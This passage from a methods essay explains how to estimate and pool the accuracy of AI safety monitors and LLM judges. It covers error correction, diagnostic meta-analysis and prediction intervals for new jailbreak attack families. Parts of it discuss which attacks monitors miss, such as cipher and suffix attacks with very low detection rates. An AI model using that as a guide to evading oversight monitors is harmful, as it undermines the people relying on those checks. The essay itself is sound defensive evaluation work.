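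Landesberg and Narayan propose a check that needs fewer labels, 50 to 200 per model. The evaluator compares the average human label with the judge's average corrected score. If they differ significantly, the evaluator either corrects that model separately or declines to report a level for it. In their benchmark, three models passed the check and a fourth, which had been instructed to be unhelpful, failed. The corrected judge had overestimated the fourth model's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check would be less sensitive when harm is rare. If 5.7% of outputs are harmful, the average of 200 labels has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the check could miss an error half as large as the true rate.

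When the judge's errors depend on the kind of output, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests correcting each group separately and then combining the results. An invented example uses responses to three kinds of request, with a specificity of 95% throughout:

| Group | Share of all outputs | Flagged | Sensitivity | *J* | Estimated share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 80% | 6.9% | 98% | 0.93 | 2% |
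| Role-play | 15% | 12.5% | 80% | 0.75 | 10% |
| Cipher | 5% | 15.8% | 32% | 0.27 | 40% |
| **All outputs** | | **8.15%** | | | **5.1%** |

The overall figure weights each group by its share of all outputs, which software can count without knowing which ones are harmful. A single correction with the test set's sensitivity of 92% would give 3.6%. The group-by-group method also uses the flagged rates to estimate how the harmful outputs are divided among the groups, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess. But a low *J* in one group can make the total imprecise. If the cipher sensitivity comes from 25 cases, its interval of 17% to 52% alone allows a total from 4.2% to 7.6%.

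Evaluators should decide in advance when a group will get its own correction, or they may choose whichever version gives the more convenient answer. Before its main audit, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* registered a rule that each group of training data would get its own correction if a test for differences in the judge's precision gave a *p* below 0.01. The result did not meet that threshold, so the researchers used shared corrections. They noted that this was not evidence that the judge erred equally in every group, because its estimated precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.89 across the training sets, and each estimate rested on few cases.

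### When to report less

A correction can make an estimate worse. Fiedler cites epidemiology work from 2003 showing that the Rogan-Gladen estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw rate. The clearest sign of this risk is an interval for *J* that includes zero, as Gemma's did in biology (−0.06 to 0.25). In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator with the most favourable result. If people have labelled a random sample of the outputs, the evaluator can report the harmful share of that sample with its interval. Otherwise, the evaluator can report the raw flagged rate, described as such, along with the judge's error rates.

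When the flagged rate is close to the judge's false-positive rate, the corrected rate should be reported as a range. Suppose a judge flags 4% of outputs, and in testing it wrongly flagged 5 of 100 outputs labelled harmless. The corrected estimate is below zero because the measured false-positive rate of 5% exceeds the flagged rate. But the judge's true specificity could be as high as 98%, in which case about 2% of outputs would be harmful. Reporting "between zero and about 2%" is therefore more accurate than reporting that the model produced no harmful outputs.

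If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report this problem in *Catching One in Five*. An automatic quality check on their company's food-ordering assistant passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and ignored the language-model judge's scores. It also flagged none of a later set of 220 conversations, although the judge had noted suspected bugs in 125 of them. No statistical correction could have recovered the number of defects from the check's verdicts, but reviewers could have started with the judge's notes and a random sample of the other conversations.

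## How to pool results from many studies and predict performance on a new attack

Published tests of the same type of monitor may report very different sensitivities. Medical researchers combine such results in a meta-analysis, a joint statistical analysis of separate studies. For a diagnostic test, it estimates the average accuracy and how much accuracy varies between studies. The variation matters most for predicting how a monitor will perform on a new attack.

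As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of the sensitivity and specificity of AI safety monitors or judges. The closest is *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak monitors that compares them in its own experiments but does not pool published results. The methods therefore have to come from medicine, where researchers already apply them to AI-based tests. *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (Mischinger, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 medical meta-analyses published in 2024, 24 of which concerned such tests.

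### Why separate averages mislead

The obvious method is to average the sensitivities and the specificities separately. This goes wrong when studies use different thresholds. Suppose three studies test the same monitor on similar cases and differ only in the threshold. At every threshold, the odds that the monitor flags a harmful case are 36 times the odds that it flags a harmless one:

| | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
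|---|---|---|
| Study with a high threshold | 1% | 27% |
| Study with a medium threshold | 5% | 65% |
| Study with a low threshold | 20% | 90% |
| **Separate averages** | **8.7%** | **61%** |
| **The monitor's true performance at 8.7%** | **8.7%** | **77%** |

Averaging sensitivity and false-positive rates across studies that used different thresholds makes the monitor look worse than it is. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, bows upwards, so the average of several points on it lies below the curve.

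Averaging log-odds avoids this error here. The log-odds, or logit, of a rate *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Averaging the logits and converting back gives a false-positive rate of 4.9% and a sensitivity of 65%, which is a point on the curve. But averaging each rate separately still discards the link between them, so a reader can't tell whether the studies differed in threshold or in how well the monitor worked. *Meta-analysis of studies of diagnostic accuracy*, a set of conference slides, notes that separate analyses of logits can provide a summary point and a curve, but formal comparisons of tests and joint regions of uncertainty require a joint model.

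The difference between the results of separate pooling and a joint model varies. In *Identification of Regional Wall Motion Abnormalities by Emergency Physicians*, separate pooling gave a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%, while a joint model gave 86% and 85%. In *Threshold-Independent Amide Proton Transfer-Weighted MRI in Post-Treatment Gliomas*, a study of brain tumour scans, separate pooling gave 88% and 78%, while a joint model gave 83% and 75%. *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews* advises reviewers to avoid separate pooling altogether.

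### The bivariate model

Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues proposed the standard joint model in *Bivariate analysis of sensitivity and specificity produces informative summary measures* (2005). It has two levels. Within a study, chance affects how many cases the test gets right. Between studies, the true sensitivity and specificity also vary. In the form that most statisticians now prefer, for study *i*,

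true positives ~ Binomial(number of harmful cases, *Se*ᵢ)

true negatives ~ Binomial(number of harmless cases, *Sp*ᵢ)

(logit *Se*ᵢ, logit *Sp*ᵢ) ~ bivariate normal with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ.

The analyst estimates five parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ₁ | Mean logit sensitivity; e^μ₁/(1 + e^μ₁) is the sensitivity in a typical (median) study |
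| μ₂ | Mean logit specificity, which converts in the same way |
| σ₁ | How much true sensitivity differs between studies |
| σ₂ | How much true specificity differs between studies |
| ρ | Whether studies with higher sensitivity tend to have lower specificity (negative) or higher specificity (positive) |

Standard deviations of logits are hard to picture, so *Evidence Synthesis of Diagnostic Test Accuracy for Decision Making* (Derezea, Ades and colleagues, 2024) converts them into ranges of sensitivity. If the median sensitivity is 60% and the standard deviation of logit sensitivity across studies (σ₁) is 0.5, true sensitivity lies between 36% and 80% in 95% of studies. The range widens to 17–91% when σ₁ is 1 and to 3–99% when σ₁ is 2.

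The correlation helps explain why results differ between studies. If ρ is −1, all the studies lie on one ROC curve and may differ only in threshold. A positive ρ suggests another cause, such as easier cases in some studies. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation*, a meta-analysis of seven studies of AI for finding lesions around tooth roots, estimated ρ at 0.62. Its summary sensitivity was 88%, but the variance between studies implies true sensitivities from about 55% to 98%. Tests of monitors could easily show the same pattern, because some benchmarks contain only clear-cut cases.

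The 2005 model approximated the counts within each study with a bell curve. Chu and Cole introduced the binomial version in 2006, according to *Robust Bootstrap Methods for Meta-Analyses of Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies* (Bedada, Fordjour and colleagues, 2026). The choice matters when a test makes few errors. If a monitor catches 50 of 50 attacks, the logit of its sensitivity is infinite, and the bell-curve version works only after an arbitrary correction, usually adding half a case to each count. In simulations for *Structural Equation Modelling-Based Meta-Analytic Model for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies* (2026), the bell-curve version also tended to underestimate how much studies differ, which would make the predicted range for a new setting too narrow.

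Studies can disagree even when they all use the same threshold. Derezea and colleagues pooled 19 studies of a blood test for heart failure, all with the same cut-off. Summary sensitivity was 95% (93–97%) and summary specificity was 63% (50–75%). The estimated σ₂ of 1.09 implies that true specificity would range from about 17% to 94% across settings. Monitors have the same problem, since a threshold set on one group of harmless prompts often gives a different false-positive rate on another.

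### From a summary point to a summary curve

If studies use different thresholds, the summary point is an average over whichever ones they happened to use. Takwoingi, Riley and Deeks (2015), in *Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health*, call such a point "clinically uninterpretable". They recommend estimating a curve instead and reading off the sensitivity at a chosen specificity.

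Rutter and Gatsonis published a model for this in 2001, the hierarchical summary ROC model. It gives each study its own ROC curve. An accuracy parameter determines how far the curve is from chance, a threshold parameter determines where on the curve the study's result falls, and all the studies share a shape parameter. Harbord, Deeks and colleagues, in *A unification of models for meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies*, related it to the bivariate model. Without covariates, the two are the same model with different parameters:

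shape β = ln(σ₂/σ₁)

mean accuracy Λ = √(σ₂/σ₁) × μ₁ + √(σ₁/σ₂) × μ₂

variance of accuracy between studies = 2σ₁σ₂(1 + ρ)

The summary curve is then

logit *Se* = e^(−β) × logit(false-positive rate) + e^(−β/2) × Λ.

In the invented example with three thresholds, β is 0 and Λ is ln 36, or 3.58. The variance of accuracy is zero because ρ is −1 and every study lies on the same curve.

Derezea and colleagues also analysed 45 studies of X-rays for early tooth decay, where the threshold depends on each dentist's judgement. They estimated β at 0.30 and Λ at 1.85. These estimates imply a sensitivity of 36% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 64% at a rate of 20%. Accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of 1.44, so differences in threshold could not explain all the variation.

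A curve is more useful than a point for choosing a monitor under a fixed limit on false positives, but it is reliable only over the range of false-positive rates in the studies. A curve from tests at 5% to 20% should not be extended to 0.1%, even if that is the highest rate a company can tolerate.

### Explaining why studies differ

Meta-regression adds characteristics of the studies, called covariates, to the model. In the bivariate version, a covariate *x* can change either mean or both:

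mean logit sensitivity = μ₁ + γ₁*x*

mean logit specificity = μ₂ + γ₂*x*

Suppose *x* is 1 for studies of multi-turn attacks and 0 for studies of single-turn attacks. If μ₁ is 1.39 and γ₁ is −1.39, typical sensitivity is 80% for single-turn attacks and 50% for multi-turn ones. If the harmless traffic is the same in both kinds of study, γ₂ should be near zero. In the hierarchical summary ROC model, a covariate can affect accuracy, threshold or the shape of the curve instead.

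Estimating the effect of even one covariate can require many studies. Takwoingi and colleagues compared 10 studies of Asian-language versions of a questionnaire for bipolar disorder with 20 studies of other versions. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disorder divided by the odds in people without it. It was 5.0 for the Asian-language versions and 9.1 for the others. The interval for the ratio of the first to the second ran from 0.25 to 1.19, so 30 studies were too few to show whether language made a difference.

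The comparison is also observational. Studies of multi-turn attacks may use newer source models or stricter thresholds, and meta-regression can't separate the effects of factors that always occur together. It is most useful for features that no single study has varied in a paired test.

#### How medical researchers do it

Mischinger and colleagues reviewed 100 meta-analyses, of which 61 investigated why results differed. Of these 61, 35 only compared subgroups of studies, and 26 used meta-regression, with or without subgroups. Mischinger and colleagues could identify the statistical model in 44 meta-analyses. The bivariate model was used in 28 and the hierarchical summary ROC model in 5, while 14, about a third, still modeled sensitivity and specificity separately, long after better methods became available. Some meta-analyses used more than one model.

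Many of the reported differences may be false positives. Meta-analyses that found at least one significant difference had examined a median of 5 characteristics, compared with 1.5 for those that tested and found none, though both groups included about the same number of studies. A researcher who tests 5 characteristics that don't matter for effects on both sensitivity and specificity, at the usual 5% level, has about a 40% chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. Only 19 of the 43 meta-analyses with an accessible plan had specified all their comparisons in advance.

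Mischinger and colleagues advise researchers to specify comparisons in advance, keep them few and label any others as exploratory. They also cite a rule of thumb of at least ten studies per covariate from the *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to medical reviews. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality accepts as few as four for a yes-or-no covariate if the studies are reasonably large.

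The review finds no sign that researchers are testing too many characteristics, because a typical subgroup contained about six studies and the Cochrane rule implies about five. This seems too generous, since the median meta-analysis had 12 studies and examined 4 characteristics, or about three studies per characteristic. Testing the characteristics one at a time makes each model easier to fit but doesn't reduce the number of chances to find an effect by luck.

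### The average and the next attack

A meta-analysis can produce an interval that describes uncertainty about the average and a prediction interval that describes where the result of a new study is likely to fall. The two can be very different, and people often use the narrower interval for the average when they need a prediction.

The results that Tehabsim and colleagues obtained for the detector MTK on Llama 2 show how far apart the two can be. With a 5% false-alarm budget, MTK's sensitivity to twelve attack families was 11.4%, 3.4%, 93.6%, 42.9%, 58.4%, 96.3%, 54.8%, 76.8%, 80.0%, 73.7%, 68.2% and 24.3%. Each family can play the part of a study. They all share one threshold and one set of harmless prompts, so only the sensitivity half of the bivariate model is needed. The calculation weights the families equally and ignores sampling error:

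1. Convert each sensitivity to a logit. For example, 11.4% becomes ln(0.114/0.886), or −2.05.
2. Find the mean of the twelve logits, 0.336, and their standard deviation *s*, 1.868.
3. For the average, calculate 0.336 ± *t* × *s*/√12. With 11 degrees of freedom, *t* is 2.201, so the interval runs from −0.85 to 1.52.
4. For a new family, calculate 0.336 ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/12), which runs from −3.94 to 4.61.
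5. Convert everything back to percentages.

| | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Typical attack family | 58% |
| 95% interval for the average | 30% to 82% |
| 95% prediction interval for a new family | 2% to 99% |

The data are therefore almost useless for predicting how MTK would do on a particular new attack. Testing more families would help little because the families differ so much from one another. With a hundred families and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval for the average would narrow to 49–67%, but the prediction interval would still be 3–98%.

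The same calculation gives about a 20% chance that MTK would catch less than a fifth of the attacks in a new family. That agrees with the data, since MTK caught less than a fifth of the attacks in two of the twelve families.

#### What the prediction assumes

Ignoring sampling error makes little difference because, with 19 to 500 prompts per family, it accounts for only about 3% of the variance of the twelve logits.

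The assumption that the families are independent draws from one population is much more doubtful. Three of the twelve are versions of the same persuasion attack, written by different language models. If we average their logits into one, ten families remain, the interval for the average widens to 26–86%, and the prediction interval widens to 1–99%. Other families are also related, including two that add suffixes and two in which a language model refines the prompt, so there may be fewer than ten independent families.

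New attacks are not random draws either, because attackers keep what works and researchers tend to publish attacks that beat existing defences. Sensitivity to a new attack can therefore fall far below the prediction interval. In MTK's results on Llama 3, eleven of the twelve attack families, all except the first suffix attack, give a typical sensitivity of 85% and a prediction interval of 32% to 99%. MTK caught 0.2% of the attacks in the excluded family. That family was chosen here with hindsight because it was the worst of the twelve, but attackers can also choose the attacks that a monitor is most likely to miss.

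A prediction interval describes how varied the known attacks are, and it applies to a new attack only if that attack arises in much the same way as they did. The monitor's sensitivity to an attack that arises differently could therefore fall below the interval's low end.

Treating individual prompts as the sample would hide most of this uncertainty. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole attack sources, ten of them held out, to calculate its intervals. Adding a second monitor to MTK let the system stop a larger share of successful attacks, with an average gain across sources of 7.4 percentage points (interval 3.3 to 11.8). Pooling all 1,729 attacks would have given a gain of 9.4 points, because sources with more successful attacks would have had more weight. Ten sources are few for this method, and the interval describes the average gain across sources,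 not the gain on a new source.

### Keeping only the studies that fit the setting

An evaluator can use what is already known about a particular new setting instead of predicting for a random one. *Estimating a test's accuracy using tailored meta-analysis* (Willis and Hyde, 2014) does this by discarding studies whose results could not have occurred in that setting.

The method uses *r*, the share of all cases that test positive in the new setting, and, if possible, the prevalence, *p*. The equation behind the Rogan-Gladen estimator relates *r* and *p* to the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

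If the test is better than chance, its false-positive rate can't exceed *r* and its sensitivity can't be below *r*. If the prevalence *p* is also known, the possible combinations of the two rates lie on a line, or in a band when *r* and *p* are uncertain. Willis and Hyde call the set of possible combinations the applicable region. For each study outside it, they find the point in the region that best fits the study's data. They drop the study if a result at least as extreme would have a probability below 2.5% at that point. They then pool the remaining studies with the bivariate model.

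For cervical screening in the UK's National Health Service, the method kept at most 17 of 68 studies. The conventional estimate, a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 75%, was far from anything the screening programme could have produced. The method's estimate was a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 98%. At a prevalence of 2.2%, this raised the estimated chance that a woman with a positive result had the abnormality from 6% to 37%.

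A study's results may also not fit a setting that looks similar to the study's own. *What is the test's accuracy in my practice population?* (Willis and Hyde, 2015) examined ten studies of a depression questionnaire, all in primary care, and found that three reported results incompatible with one general practice in the UK.

Tailoring does not always improve the estimate. Freeman, Willis and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing outcomes from tailored meta-analysis*, checked it against health records from UK general practices, using a stool test for inflammatory bowel disease:

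| Source of the estimate | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practice records | | 93% | 61% |
| Conventional meta-analysis | 14 | 94% | 67% |
| Tailored, binomial selection | 3 | 87% | 65% |
| Tailored, distance-based selection | 9 | 98% | 68% |

Neither tailored estimate was closer to the local result than the conventional one. The conventional estimate still did not fit the setting, because it implies that 35% of patients would test positive and 40% did. Small studies are also less likely to be excluded by the selection, because their results are compatible with a wider range of true values.

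#### The limits of tailoring for monitors

The method looks attractive because a company can easily measure its monitor's flag rate. Suppose a monitor flags between 1.9% and 2.1% of requests, and an audit suggests that 0.5% to 1% of requests are harmful. The false-positive rate must then be between 0.9% and 2.1%. This range rules out a study that found a false-positive rate of 15%, unless the study was small enough for chance to explain the result.

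Sensitivity, however, could be anything from about 2% to 100%. When harm is rare, harmful requests produce so few of the flags that the overall flag rate gives almost no information about how many the monitor misses. Evaluators can therefore use tailoring to select studies with a suitable threshold, but not studies with a suitable mix of attacks. To judge the mix, they have to compare the test cases with the harm expected in use, as in direct standardisation.

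### What counts as a study of a monitor

In medicine, a new study usually means new patients. AI researchers often test many systems on one set of cases. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) scored 54 judges on the same 1,994 samples. Treating these as 54 studies would make the average look far too certain, because every result depends on the same samples and the same annotators. If any two results have a correlation of *c*, then *k* results contain about as much information on the average as

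*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*]

independent ones. With 54 judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

An analyst with results for several monitors on several benchmarks can model both sources of variation:

logit sensitivity = μ + monitor effect + benchmark effect + remaining variation.

The spread of the benchmark effects shows how much a result depends on the test cases. To predict how a known monitor will do on a new benchmark, the analyst uses the monitor's estimated effect and treats the benchmark effect as unknown. Predicting performance on new attacks works the same way, but the model must also include an effect for each attack family. None of this works if each monitor was tested on only one benchmark, because the monitor and benchmark effects then can't be separated.

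Testing monitors on the same cases makes the comparison fair, since no monitor gets an easier test. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) scored several judges on two human-labelled sets. JADES was the most accurate on both, with 92.3% and 95.2%, and StrongREJECT came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. The comparison still rests on two samples of cases, however many judges took part. A meta-analysis of such comparisons should pool the difference in accuracy between two judges on each set, and calculate the uncertainty of each difference from counts of the cases on which the judges disagreed.

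#### Missing counts and shared training data

The bivariate model needs the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that numerous studies measure how often a judge agrees with people. Agreement alone is not enough to recover those counts, but they can sometimes be calculated when a study reports other figures. On one of its two test sets, JADES had an accuracy of 92.3%, an F1 of 92.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. If the F1 is for harmful outputs, about 52% of the outputs were harmful and JADES caught about 91% of them. Combining these rates with the size of the test set gives the counts, apart from rounding.

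A monitor's training data and benchmarks can also come from the same dataset. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a monitor trained on WildGuardMix, a public dataset whose test portion is also one of the paper's main benchmarks. The paper also reports a test on another dataset, WildJailbreak. A meta-analysis should record whether each result comes from a benchmark related to the monitor's training data, and analyse those results separately or include the overlap as a covariate. Otherwise, a monitor could look more sensitive only because more of its tests resembled its training data.

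#### Results that nobody publishes

Pooling can't correct for poor results that researchers don't publish. Suppose several developers each test a monitor on five attack families and publish only the best result. If sensitivity varies between families as much as MTK's did on Llama 2, the pooled estimate will be about 92%, although the monitors catch 58% of attacks in a typical family. Adding more studies of this kind would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

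Selection can also be less deliberate. A team may release the random seed that worked best, which could explain the high rank of MTK's published seeds. It may also stop testing on a benchmark that seems uninformative. Results from independent testers who announced their attack families in advance deserve more trust, and an analyst should check whether they differ from developers' own results.

#### Too few studies

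After grouping results that share cases, an analyst may have only five or ten independent studies of a monitor. The Cochrane rule allows at most one covariate for that many studies, although harm category, attack family, output style and source model could all matter. The analyst would have to choose one in advance or wait for more data. Five or ten studies may also be too few to estimate the basic model's five parameters.

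Derezea and colleagues suggest simplifications for small datasets. Setting σ₁ equal to σ₂ makes the summary curve symmetrical, and assuming that all studies lie on one curve removes the correlation as well. The second assumption would be hard to defend for monitors, because test sets differ in difficulty as well as in threshold.

Another option is a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior information about plausible parameter values. Derezea and colleagues describe two priors for σ₁, one with a 5% chance of a value above 1 and the other with a 5% chance of a value above 2. MTK's logits had a standard deviation of 1.87 across attack families on Llama 2. The tighter prior gives almost no probability to a value that high and could make the prediction interval much too narrow, so the wider one is safer until researchers have measured the variation for more monitors.
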